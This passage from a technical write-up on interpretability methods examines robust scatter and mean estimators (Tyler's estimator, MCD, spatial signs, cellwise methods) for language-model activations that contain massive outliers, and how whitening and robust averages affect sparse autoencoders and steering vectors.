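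The *median of means* divides the tokens into random groups, averages each group and takes the geometric median of the averages. It mainly helps with heavy tails. The geometric median of lopsided data differs from the mean even without bad tokens. Group averages are distributed more symmetrically, so their geometric median is closer to the true mean. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, large errors of the geometric median are about as rare as they would be with Gaussian data, up to a confidence level that rises with the number of points (here, the groups). But one massive activation corrupts its group's average. At $p=1\%$, groups of 69 or more tokens are more likely than not to contain one, and the method fails.

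For a long time, fast robust estimators had errors that grew with the dimension. The *Tukey median*, a point that is central in every direction at once, avoids this problem for Gaussian data, but the best known algorithms for computing it take time exponential in $D$. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) dates the first methods without either drawback to 2016. One such method, the filter, finds a direction in which the variance is larger than expected, removes the tokens that are extreme along it, and repeats. In the example, it would quickly find a variance of 9,901 instead of the expected 1. With real activations, the analyst must first decide how much variance to expect, and concepts also produce directions of high variance.

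### Maronna's and Tyler's estimators of scatter

Once we have subtracted a centre, an *M-estimator of scatter* is a weighted covariance in which distant tokens count for less. Maronna's version solves

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u\!\left(x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i\right)x_ix_i^\top$$

where the weight $u(s)$ never increases with the squared distance $s$, and $s\,u(s)$ stays below some limit $K$. The matrix $\Sigma$ appears on both sides because the distances depend on the answer. One starts with the identity matrix, computes the distances and weights, updates $\Sigma$, and repeats until it stops changing. The choice $u(s)=(D+\nu)/(\nu+s)$ gives the maximum-likelihood estimate for a Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom.

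*Tyler's estimator* is the limit as $\nu$ goes to zero, with $u(s)=D/s$:

$$\Sigma=\frac Dn\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_ix_i^\top}{x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i}$$

Multiplying a token by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so only the token's direction matters. The equation therefore determines $\Sigma$ only up to a constant factor, which an analyst has to fix separately, for instance by choosing the trace of $\Sigma$.

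This makes Tyler's estimator well suited to tokens that differ in scale. In the elliptical model $x=r\,\Sigma^{1/2}z$, the scale $r$ cancels, so the estimate is exactly what Gaussian tokens would have given. In the earlier case with a kurtosis of 103, 10,000 tokens are then as informative as nearly 10,000 Gaussian ones, instead of 291. The estimator also has little downside when tails are light, since Romanov and colleagues prove that on several broad classes of such data, both Tyler's and Maronna's estimators are close to a rescaled sample covariance.

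### Why aligned outliers defeat them

Massive activations differ from other heavy tails because they all point in nearly the same direction. In the example, symmetry makes Tyler's estimate diagonal. If we scale the other entries to 1, the first entry $s$ satisfies approximately

$$1=\frac{1-p}{s}+pD\,\frac{M^2}{M^2+Ds},\qquad M=1000$$

The first term comes from the ordinary tokens and the second from the outliers. The second term is always below $pD$. If $pD$ is less than 1, the first term has to supply the rest, and $s$ stays below about $1/(1-pD)$ however large $M$ is. If $pD$ is greater than 1, the second term can only come down to 1 if $s$ grows with $M^2$:

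$$s\approx\left(p-\frac1D\right)M^2$$

The sample covariance gives a variance of about $pM^2$. Above the threshold, Tyler's estimator in effect reduces $p$ by only $1/D$. At $p=0.05\%$, it gives 2.0 instead of 501, and at the threshold of 0.1%, it gives 32 instead of 1,000. At 1%, it gives 9,010 instead of 9,901, only 9% less.

The threshold agrees with a theorem in *Robust subspace recovery by Tyler's M-estimator* (Zhang, 2018). If more than a share $k/D$ of the points lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the points are otherwise in general position, the iteration converges to a matrix whose range is that subspace. If every subspace holds less than its $k/D$ share, a unique full-rank solution exists. For a single line, the threshold is $1/D$. Zhang calls the points in the subspace inliers because the goal there is to recover the subspace. When we estimate the scatter of ordinary tokens,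 the massive activations are the inliers in Zhang's sense, so the estimator finds them instead. In the example, they lie about 2° off a perfect line, so the matrix does not collapse completely.

Standard collections of activations are far above this threshold. With one massive activation per 128-token text and 4,096 coordinates, the outliers' share of tokens is 32 times $1/D$. Texts would need to be longer than 4,096 tokens to bring the share below the threshold. Massive activations often occupy several coordinates, but this doesn't help, because their values in those coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so the outliers still lie close to a single line.

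Maronna's estimators have the same weakness. *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (Tyler, 2014, written in 1986) shows that their exact breakdown point is the smaller of $1/K$ and $1-D/K$, and never exceeds $1/(D+1)$. For the Student-t weights with three degrees of freedom, $K$ is $D+3$, so the breakdown point is 0.1% in 1,000 dimensions. Outliers that share a line or plane through the centre cause this weakness. If the outliers are not aligned this way, choosing $K=2D$ gives a breakdown point close to one half.

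Simulations with unaligned outliers can therefore give much more encouraging results. *Robust M-Estimation of Scatter Matrices via Precision Structure Shrinkage* (2026) tested Tyler's estimator and several others on Student-t data with as little as one degree of freedom, and none broke down. For activations, the two results suggest first removing the tokens with massive activations, identified by their position or the length of their activation vectors, and then using Tyler's estimator to handle the remaining heavy tails.

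### When tokens are scarce

Tyler's estimator needs more tokens than coordinates. *Regularised* versions relax this by mixing in the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\frac Dn\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_ix_i^\top}{x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i}+\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,I$$

Sun, Babu and Palomar (2014) proved in *Regularized Tyler's Scatter Estimator* that the estimator exists for $n$ tokens with $D$ coordinates if the data come from a continuous distribution and $n>D/(1+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the regularization strength. With $\alpha=1$ and 4,096 coordinates, 2,049 tokens are enough. In general, no $k$-dimensional subspace may contain a fraction $(1+\alpha)k/D$ or more of the tokens.

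The threshold for aligned outliers rises by the same factor, to $(1+\alpha)/D$. In the example at $p=1\%$, setting $\alpha=1$ still leaves the first coordinate with about 4,000 times the scatter of the others. Setting $\alpha=10$ reduces this ratio to 10, but the identity matrix then supplies 91% of the weight, and the real correlations between coordinates shrink to roughly a tenth. Regularisation mainly helps when there are too few tokens, and it protects against massive activations only by discarding most of the correlation between coordinates.

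*Efficient Estimation of Regularized Tyler's M-Estimator Using Approximate LOOCV* (Abou-Moustafa, 2025) chooses the amount of mixing by how well the estimate predicts held-out tokens, with an approximation that avoids refitting for every token. The exact weight function matters less than the amount of mixing. *Large-dimensional behavior of regularized Maronna's M-estimators of covariance matrices* (Auguin, Morales-Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) shows that without outliers, the best-tuned versions of many such estimators are as accurate as a well-tuned mixture of the sample covariance and the identity.

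### The minimum covariance determinant

The *minimum covariance determinant* (MCD) excludes suspicious tokens completely. It searches for the $h$ tokens, at least half of the sample, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and uses their mean and covariance (with a correction factor). The determinant measures the volume the data occupy, so the method finds the most compact majority. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) illustrates the method with 13 measurements on 59 wines. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the wines, but seven stood out clearly when the distance was based on the MCD.

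The MCD assumes that a majority of tokens are clean and come from one single-peaked elliptical distribution. Its breakdown point can reach almost one half, and alignment does not lower it. In the example, the exact solution with $h$ set to 75% of the tokens excludes every outlier at $p=1\%$ and estimates the first coordinate's scatter at about 1.

Finding that solution is difficult because there are too many subsets to try them all. The standard algorithm, FastMCD, draws $D+1$ random tokens and computes their mean and covariance. It then selects the $h$ tokens closest to that mean in Mahalanobis distance, recomputes the mean and covariance from them, and repeats. Each repetition lowers the determinant or leaves it unchanged, but the result may be only a local minimum, so the algorithm tries many random starts.

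In high dimensions, almost every random start contains outliers. With $p=1\%$, the chance that 1,001 random tokens are all ordinary is one in 23,000. For 4,096 coordinates, it is about one in $10^{18}$. The steps can still reach the right subset from a contaminated start, but they are not guaranteed to. For activations, it is better to start from the tokens with unexceptional lengths. In the example, ordinary tokens have lengths close to 32 and outliers have lengths close to 1,000, so length alone separates them.

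The MCD also needs more data. It is defined only for $n>2D$, and Hubert and colleagues recommend $n>5D$, or more than 20,480 tokens for 4,096 coordinates. At 20,480 tokens, its highest possible breakdown point is 40%.

### Spatial signs, and why normalising tokens has a similar effect

A simpler approach is to give every token the same length. The *spatial-sign covariance* subtracts the geometric median $m$, divides each token by its length, and averages:

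$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(x_i-m)(x_i-m)^\top}{\lVert x_i-m\rVert^2}$$

Every token contributes equally, whatever its size. In the example at $p=1\%$, the first coordinate's share of the total falls from 91% to 1.1%. The first coordinate is still PC1, because its share is 11 times that of an ordinary coordinate, but it no longer hides the other coordinates.

*Breakdown points of penalized and hybrid M-estimators of covariance* (2020) gives the breakdown point of $S$ as about one half. For elliptical data with finite variance, $S$ has the same principal components as the covariance, in the same order, but its eigenvalues are closer together. If the two-coordinate example with variances 9 and 1 were Gaussian, the spatial-sign shares would be 75% and 25%, compared with 90% and 10% for the covariance. PCA can use $S$ directly, but whitening with it would shrink the strongest directions too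 little.

Tyler's estimator corrects this compression by repeating the calculation in whitened coordinates. Starting from the identity matrix, its first step gives exactly $D$ times the spatial-sign covariance. Further steps improve the estimate below the threshold but remove the protection against outliers above it. At $p=1\%$, the first coordinate's relative scatter grows from 11 after the first step to 112, 1,016, 5,068 and 8,374 over the next four, and eventually converges to 9,010. With aligned outliers, stopping after one step is therefore much safer than iterating to convergence.

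Researchers who normalise each token before analysing it, as OpenAI did for its GPT-2 SAEs, are in effect using spatial signs. After RMSNorm without its learned gains, the average of $xx^\top$ is $D$ times the spatial-sign covariance, centred at zero instead of the geometric median.

The difference in centre matters when activations have a constant offset, because normalisation alone leaves the offset's share of each token unchanged. Robust centring should therefore come before normalisation.

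### Cost and sample size with thousands of coordinates

The table compares the scatter estimators for 4,096 coordinates. The outlier columns come from the 1,000-coordinate example and give the first coordinate's scatter relative to that of the others.

| Estimator | Outliers at 0.05% | Outliers at 1% | Breakdown point | Tokens needed | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 501 | 9,901 | 0 | 4,097 to invert it | 1 |
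| Tyler | 2.0 | 9,010 | 0.02% if aligned | 4,097 | one per iteration |
| MCD, exact solution | 1.0 | 1.0 | up to 50% | 8,193, better 20,480 | several hundred |
| Spatial signs | 1.5 | 11 | about 50% | 4,097 to invert it | 1, after centring |

These estimators are rarely too slow to compute. A pass over the data takes about $nD^2$ multiplications, or 340 billion for 20,480 tokens, which a modern graphics processor completes in under a second. Each step of Tyler's estimator and the MCD also inverts a matrix, which takes on the order of $D^3$ operations. For streamed activations, Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection*, update a geometric median of the matrices $(x-m)(x-m)^\top$ batch by batch, using on the order of $nD^2$ operations in total. In the example at 1%, that median would give the first coordinate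 about 11, much as spatial signs do.

Sampling noise is a bigger problem, and robust estimators do not reduce it. Even if all directions have equal variance, the eigenvalues of a sample covariance computed from five tokens per coordinate range from about 0.31 to 2.09 times that variance, so whitening would treat identical directions as if their variances differed almost sevenfold. With 100 tokens per coordinate, or 409,600 tokens for 4,096 coordinates, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21. *On eigenvalues of a high-dimensional spatial-sign covariance matrix* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the eigenvalues of the spatial-sign covariance spread out in the same general way.

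### Robust PCA

Some methods estimate the main directions without first estimating a scatter matrix. One such method chooses the subspace with the smallest sum of distances to the tokens, instead of squared distances. Zhang and Lerman (2011) point out in *A Novel M-Estimator for Robust PCA* that a single token can make this method fail, because the best subspace has to pass through that token if it lies far enough away.

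Their own method looks for a symmetric matrix $Q$ with trace one that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Qx_i\rVert$$

If the lengths were squared, the solution $Q$ would be a multiple of the inverse sample covariance. Without the squares, $Q$ is a robust substitute for that inverse, and its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues span the estimated subspace. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global, and a reweighting algorithm similar to Weiszfeld's solves it quickly. Zhang and Lerman suggest first scaling all tokens to unit length, but warn that outliers concentrated along a line can still have the same effect as one very large outlier.

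We can work out when this happens in the example. Let $Q$ have first entry $q$ and equal other entries $(1-q)/(D-1)$. For unit-length tokens and small $q$, the average of $\lVert Qx\rVert$ is approximately

$$p\,q+(1-p)\,\frac{1-q}{D-1}$$

When $p>1/D$, this falls as $q$ shrinks, so the method pushes $q$ towards zero and selects the outlier direction as the main one. Its threshold is therefore the same as for Tyler's estimator.

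Another kind of robust PCA splits the table of activations into a low-rank part and a sparse part that holds the corrupted entries. Candès and colleagues guaranteed an exact split when the corrupted entries occur at random positions. Massive activations violate this condition because they stay in the same few coordinates. A table whose only non-zero entries lie in one column is both sparse and rank one, so it could belong to either part.

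### Bad rows and bad columns

All the scatter estimators so far operate on whole tokens, which are the rows of the activation matrix, and protect against a few bad rows among many good ones. An outlier dimension is a problem with a column, and there are no particular bad rows to remove.

Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of the clean example by 100, so that it is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 on every token. Tyler's estimator, Maronna's and the MCD are all affine-equivariant, so the coordinate's diagonal entry in the scatter matrix grows by a factor of 10,000 and keeps its 91% share of the total, as in the ordinary covariance. Spatial signs are not affine-equivariant, but they lower the share only to 69%. Preserving a large coordinate is useful when the aim is to estimate a constant offset and subtract it, but it means that robust estimation does not help when the coordinate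 dominates the covariance.

Some coordinates fall between these extremes, with large values on some tokens and ordinary values on the rest. If six coordinates each had outliers on a random 20% of tokens, 74% of tokens would contain at least one, close to the 75% that Dettmers and colleagues observed. A method that needs most tokens to be free of outliers would fail, even though 80% of the values in each of these coordinates would be ordinary.

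*Cell-wise* robust methods suit this setting because they assess each value, or cell, instead of the whole row. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) reviews their theory. If each cell is bad with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, a share $1-(1-\epsilon)^D$ of rows contains at least one bad cell. With 1,000 coordinates, 0.1% of bad cells affects 63% of rows. For a token with a massive activation, cell-wise methods keep the thousands of ordinary values that a row-wise method would discard or downweight.

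Tolerating many bad cells requires giving up some equivariance. Hubert and colleagues define a cell-wise breakdown point by the share of bad cells in any column, and prove that it cannot exceed about $1/D$ for a rotation-equivariant centre. If one cell in each row is changed so that the row's coordinates add up to a million, and the changes are spread evenly over the $D$ columns, only a share $1/D$ of each column is bad. But all the tokens now lie on a distant plane, so a rotation-equivariant centre must lie there too. The coordinate-wise median need not, and it tolerates almost 50% bad cells per column. A similar limit applies to affine-equivariant covariances and to rotation-equivariant PCA. This limit is separate from the one for aligned tokens, since here every row contains a bad cell.

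Cell-wise methods therefore depend on the coordinate system. They suit models trained with Adam, because the extreme values in those models usually fall in a few coordinates, but they may not suit models trained with rotation-based optimisers such as OrthoAdam. Any cell-wise correction should come before PCA, whitening or another rotation, which would spread each bad cell over its whole row.

*The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2022) introduces a cell-wise version of the MCD that treats suspicious cells as missing and fits a Gaussian to the others, with a penalty for each cell it flags. This version is practical only up to about 20 dimensions. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Covariance in High Dimensions* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2025) gives a method for larger problems. The method divides each column by a robust measure of its spread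 and fits a low-dimensional subspace with one loss function that limits the effect of single cells and another that limits the effect of whole rows. It then estimates the scatter inside and outside that subspace, adds regularisation, and restores the original scales.

That last step restores an outlier dimension's large variance. An analyst who does not want such a coordinate to dominate PCA can leave the columns divided by their robust spreads. The analyst has to choose how much each coordinate should count, because no estimator can determine this from the data alone.

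*Wrapping* is the simplest cell-wise method for thousands of coordinates. It measures each value's distance from its column's median in robust standard deviations. With the usual settings, it leaves values within 1.5 deviations unchanged, shrinks larger ones gradually towards the median, and replaces anything beyond 4 with the median. An ordinary covariance or PCA is then computed on the wrapped data. Hubert and colleagues report its use on data with 921,600 dimensions. In the example at $p=1\%$, wrapping neutralises every outlier and keeps the other 999 coordinates of the affected tokens.

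Wrapping replaces extreme values with the median whether they are massive activations or part of a genuine heavy tail. It would replace about one value in 16,000 in a Gaussian column, but 2% of the values in a column that follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. That 2% could include values from the tokens on which a concept is most strongly present.

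## Do whitening and robust averages give better concept directions?

A more accurate mean or covariance helps interpretability only if it leads to better directions. Relevant experiments cover two common steps: whitening activations before training an SAE, and averaging activations to get a steering vector.

### What whitening changes in an SAE

If an SAE measures its error in whitened coordinates, its loss is the squared Mahalanobis length of the error:

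$$\lVert W(x-\hat x)\rVert^2=(x-\hat x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\hat x)$$

After whitening, every principal component counts equally toward the FVU. In the two-coordinate example with variances 9 and 1, an SAE that missed 5% of the variance along PC1 and 80% along the other direction had an FVU of 12.5%. In whitened coordinates, its FVU is 42.5%, the average of 5% and 80%.

Equal weighting also amplifies noise. Suppose every direction contains random noise with variance 0.01. In a direction with a total variance of 1, noise makes up 1% of the variance. A direction that contains only noise has a variance of 0.01, so whitening stretches it tenfold and gives the noise as much weight as any concept. To limit this, researchers add a small constant $\epsilon$ to each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ and multiply component $i$ by $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i+\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the noise direction ends up with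 a variance of 0.09, and the direction that started with a variance of 1 ends up with 0.91.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) is the largest test of whitening. Its SAEs encode and decode whitened activations, but the whitening is undone before the error is computed, so the error keeps its original weights. Whitening can still change how the sparsity constraint treats features. Suppose all dictionary entries have unit length, and two features contribute one standard deviation each, the first along PC1 and the second along the other direction. Without whitening, their strengths are 3 and 1, so a TopK SAE with a single active feature would keep the PC1 feature. After whitening, both have a strength of 1, and an L1 penalty penalizes them equally.

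Whitening can also make concepts easier to separate. Suppose that $x=As$, where the columns of $A$ are the true concept directions and the entries of $s$ are independent with variance one. The covariance is then $\Sigma=AA^\top$, so

$$(\Sigma^{-1/2}A)(\Sigma^{-1/2}A)^\top=I$$

If there are as many concepts as coordinates, whitening makes the concept directions perpendicular. Sarawatula and Klindt simulated two sparse concepts in two dimensions and tried every pair of directions on a grid of 1,024 angles. The directions that gave the sparsest codes matched the true ones only after whitening. This works only if the concepts are non-Gaussian, because a whitened Gaussian has the same distribution in every direction.

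The simulation is only a rough guide to real SAEs, which have far more dictionary entries than coordinates. Whitening cannot make 16,384 directions all perpendicular to one another in 768 dimensions.

### Better probing, worse reconstruction

Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening. They used 500 million tokens per SAE and dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features, then scored the SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. These are the averages over all settings:

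| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved next-token prediction | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted ablation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The probing score is a one-feature classifier's average accuracy over 35 yes-or-no tasks. The next test removes 20 features to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should predict profession. Targeted ablation tests whether removing 20 features linked to one class lowers accuracy on that class alone.

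The probing result is the most convincing, because accuracy rose by about 5.5 percentage points for both kinds of SAE. The other two tests improved only for ReLU SAEs, and the small differences for TopK SAEs were not statistically significant. The targeted ablation score rose by 372% for ReLU SAEs, but it started close to zero and remained below the score of an ordinary TopK SAE. The ReLU comparison is also less reliable, because the same sparsity penalty affects whitened activations differently. The SAEs in a pair therefore probably differed in how many features fired, a number that TopK fixes.

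Reconstruction was worse in every case. Explained variance is a poor measure of lost content when one component dominates, but the model's predictions also got slightly worse when it ran on the reconstructions. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that the whitened SAEs may have used some of their capacity to represent noise.

Sampling error may have contributed. The covariance was estimated from 20,480 activations for Pythia, which has 768 coordinates, and from 32,768 for Gemma, which has 2,304. Gemma had only 14 tokens per coordinate. Even if every direction had a variance of 1 and the tokens were independent and Gaussian, the estimated variances would range from 0.54 to 1.60. Whitening would then stretch some directions 1.7 times as much as others because of sampling error alone.

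### Dead features when few directions vary

Uneven variance can also leave features dead, even after centring has removed any constant offset. In the extreme case, all activations lie along one direction $v$, so $x=a\,v$. A feature's score is then its weight along $v$ multiplied by $a$. A TopK SAE with 64 active features would select the same 64 whenever $a$ is positive and another 64 whenever it is negative, so 98.4% of 8,192 features would never fire.

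The genomic model Evo1, where four components hold 99% of the variance, comes close to this case. Simon and colleagues found that, after centring, training revived few of its dead features, and the dead share fell only from 73% to about 58%. Live features' scores typically had 2.9 times the variance of dead features' scores, but high variance alone did not keep a feature alive. When two features follow the same dominant component, the one with the smaller weight peaks on the same tokens as the other but never scores higher.

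They then evened out the variances step by step, by rescaling each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ to

$$\lambda_i^{\,1-\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves the data unchanged, and $\alpha=1$ whitens it fully. As $\alpha$ increased, the share of dead features fell steadily from 73% to zero at about $\alpha=0.6$. At that setting, a direction that originally had 1,000 times the variance of another still has 16 times as much, so partial whitening can eliminate dead features while amplifying noise much less than full whitening does. Scaling every coordinate to variance one without rotating the data left 49% of features dead because correlations between coordinates kept the variance concentrated.

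Full whitening also removed all dead features in early layers of four other models, where centring had left 21% to 26% dead. These counts come from untrained SAEs, so they show that every feature can start learning, but not that the features will come to represent concepts.

Massive activations also concentrate the variance in one component, but they do not kill features in this way, because TopK ranks the features separately for each token. As with $\gamma$, Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each token before measuring the concentration. Their measure is the *effective rank*,

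$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is component $i$'s share of the variance. If $k$ components share the variance equally, the effective rank is $k$. They recommend whitening when it is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. In Evo1 it was 0.07%, or about three dimensions.

### Starting features in the active subspace

One can instead leave the activations unchanged and choose better starting directions for the features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* for the vectors that attention blocks add to the residual stream. These attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimension, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs. Wang and colleagues measured effective rank after excluding activations of extreme length, which can inflate the variance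 along a few directions.

Wang and colleagues compute the shares from standard deviations instead of variances, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Simon and colleagues. For the two-coordinate example with variances 9 and 1, the formula with standard deviations gives an effective rank of 1.75, while the formula above, which uses variances, gives 1.38.

*Active subspace initialisation* starts with random dictionary directions and projects them onto the leading components:

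$$W_{\text{dec}}\leftarrow VV^\top W_{\text{dec}},\qquad W_{\text{enc}}=W_{\text{dec}}^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the leading components of the activations, so every feature starts in directions where the activations vary. The loss stays the same, and training can still move the features out of this subspace.

Ordinary training of a million features on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B left 87% of them dead. The new starting directions alone reduced this share but still left many features dead. The share fell below 1% when Wang and colleagues also replaced Adam with SparseAdam. Adam divides each update by the typical size of past gradients, which shrinks while a feature is inactive because its gradients are zero. With common settings, the first update after a long inactive period is about three times the normal size, which can make the feature inactive again. SparseAdam updates its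 running averages only when the feature has a gradient, so they don't decay while it is inactive.

The number of live features was a poor guide to quality in these experiments. At the largest dictionary sizes, the auxiliary loss AuxK left fewer features dead than active subspace initialisation did but gave a higher reconstruction error, so the features it revived evidently contributed little.

The method does not replace whitening when the variance is extremely concentrated. For Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that it helped only if they kept one or two components, which means the whole dictionary starts out confined to a line or a plane. The method also helps little where the activations already spread over most directions, as they do in most residual streams.

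### Whitening compared with removing PC1

Delisle and Tan compared whitening with PC1 bypass, which removes PC1 before training and restores it afterwards. The table shows the share of variance outside PC1 that each SAE missed (content FVU) and the model's next-token loss when run on the reconstructions. Each SAE used 64 numbers per token, and for bypass one of these was the PC1 coefficient.

| Model | Content FVU, standard | Whitened | Bypass | Loss, standard | Whitened | Bypass |
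|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 4.114 | 4.136 | 4.116 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 21.8% | 21.9% | 3.196 | 3.202 | 3.184 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 19.6% | 20.2% | 2.505 | 2.465 | 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 20.0% | 19.5% | 3.042 | 3.041 | 3.036 |

Only Qwen benefited much. Whitening reduced its content error by 39.4%, and bypass by 37.6%. But whitening raised total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, while bypass lowered it. We calculate from the published figures that about three quarters of the whitened SAE's total error lay along PC1. This error did little harm, since the model predicted text equally well with whitening and with bypass. Total error was again misleading, this time because it made the whitened SAE look worse than the standard SAE when it was actually better.

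The two methods may have performed alike in Qwen because they did nearly the same thing. Delisle and Tan set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ times the largest eigenvalue. PC1 is so dominant in Qwen that the average variance of the other components is about 300 times smaller than this $\epsilon$. Dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda_i+\epsilon}$ therefore cuts PC1's share of the variance from 99.9% to about 8% but rescales nearly all the other components by the same factor. The result is good evidence for shrinking PC1 but weak evidence for full whitening.

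### What if outliers contaminate the whitening matrix?

In Qwen, then, the massive activations determined how much every other direction was whitened. The same thing happens in the earlier example with 1,000 independent coordinates. If the first coordinate is 15,000 on 1% of tokens, its variance is about 2.2 million, and the same rule gives an $\epsilon$ of about 220. If two ordinary directions have variances of 9 and 1 before whitening, their variances still differ by a factor of 8.7 afterward. Setting $\epsilon$ relative to the median eigenvalue would avoid this, because a single extreme component hardly changes the median.

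When the extreme value is 1,000, whitening reduces the outliers to about 10, so they no longer dominate the loss. But as with cosine similarity, it also shrinks the coordinate's ordinary variation to 0.01, so an SAE will probably miss any concept represented in that variation.

A robust covariance, by contrast, would correctly estimate the coordinate's variance as 1, so whitening would preserve its ordinary variation. However, the outliers would stay at 1,000 and still account for 91% of the variance in the whitened data. Robust whitening therefore helps an SAE only if the analyst also removes the extreme tokens from training, limits their values or handles their direction separately.

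Sarawatula and Klindt used the ordinary covariance. Their texts were 1,024 tokens long, so a random sample of 20,480 tokens would include about 20 first tokens. If those tokens had massive activations and stayed in the sample, they would determine the scale of the largest component. Chance variation in the number of first tokens sampled would alone change that component's estimated variance by around 22%.

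Linear discriminant probes have the same trade-off because they also multiply by the inverse covariance. A robust covariance restores the first coordinate's proper weight on ordinary tokens, but a massive activation can then determine a token's entire score.

For concept erasure, it matters which quantity the analyst estimates robustly. The LEACE formula removes the whole cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}$ between activations and labels for any invertible $W$:

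$$\Sigma_{XZ}-W^{-1}P\,W\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0$$

This holds because $P$ leaves $W\Sigma_{XZ}$ unchanged. A whitening matrix from a robust covariance therefore preserves the guarantee against linear classifiers, although the eraser may no longer minimize the mean squared change. Using a robust estimate of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ would break the guarantee. If massive activations were more common in one group, the estimate would leave out most of the resulting difference in means, and a linear classifier could still use that difference.

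### Robust averages for steering vectors

A steering vector is computed from only two means, but outliers can distort those too. In the earlier example with unequal shares of outlier tokens, the steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the true direction. Replacing the means with geometric medians would reduce the false difference in the first coordinate from 10 to about 0.33 and raise the cosine similarity to 0.99. Excluding the outlier tokens would work at least as well.

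Training data can also be wrong without being extreme. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tests how well different averages work on such data in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. It covers six behaviours, including power-seeking, a survival instinct and a preference for immediate rewards. For each behaviour, it uses 800 pairs of responses to compute the vector and 200 to test it. In each pair, only one response shows the behaviour.

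Their main score is how strongly the steered model favours the answer that shows the behaviour over the alternative. They tuned the steering strength once, using the vector from clean data, and kept it fixed, so a vector that became shorter steered less.

In one test, they replaced a share $\epsilon$ of the pairs with strings of random characters. If such strings have the same average activation $c$ in both groups, the difference of means becomes

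$$\big[(1-\epsilon)\mu^{+}+\epsilon c\big]-\big[(1-\epsilon)\mu^{-}+\epsilon c\big]=(1-\epsilon)\,\theta$$

In another, they swapped the two labels in a share $\epsilon$ of the pairs, which gives

$$\big[(1-\epsilon)\mu^{+}+\epsilon\mu^{-}\big]-\big[(1-\epsilon)\mu^{-}+\epsilon\mu^{+}\big]=(1-2\epsilon)\,\theta$$

Apart from sampling error, neither change affects the vector's direction, but both shorten it. With 20% wrong data, the vector keeps 80% of its length in the first case and 60% in the second, where labels are swapped. With 40% wrong data, it keeps 60% and 20% respectively. As expected, the measured cosine similarity with the clean vector hardly changed, while the length shrank, especially with swapped labels.

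Random strings had little effect on steering even when they made up 40% of the data. Swapped labels clearly weakened steering for most behaviours once they exceeded 20%. Overall, the ordinary mean tolerated 10% to 20% wrong data. Anderson and colleagues point out that much of the remaining damage would disappear if one could adjust the vector's length, so simply retuning the steering strength may work as well as a robust mean.

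### The Lee–Valiant estimator

The robust mean that worked best comes from *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (Lee and Valiant, 2022). Their algorithm first centres the data with an existing robust estimator. It then removes a calculated number of the points farthest from this centre and averages the rest. Anderson and colleagues describe a slightly different version that starts from the ordinary mean and gives distant points less weight instead of removing them.

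When up to 30% of the pairs were random strings, the vector from this estimator steered as well as one computed from clean data alone. When the wrong pairs had swapped labels instead, it nearly matched the clean vector, except when 40% of pairs were swapped. The estimator mainly restored part of the vector's lost length, and the direction was about as accurate as with the ordinary mean. On clean data, the estimator made almost no difference.

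The estimator's theoretical guarantee does not cover these results, because it assumes heavy-tailed samples from a single distribution, with no wrong examples. It also requires a high effective dimension, which Lee and Valiant define as the total variance divided by the largest variance along any direction. If massive activations put 97% of the variance into PC1, the effective dimension is 1.03, so the extreme tokens would have to be removed before the guarantee could apply.

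### Why most other robust means failed

Anderson and colleagues also tried a method that trims extreme values in each coordinate, the median of means, and quantum entropy scoring, which finds directions with suspiciously high variance and removes the points responsible. Most of these methods gave almost the same vectors as the ordinary mean. Taking a robust mean of the differences within each pair did not consistently improve the results.

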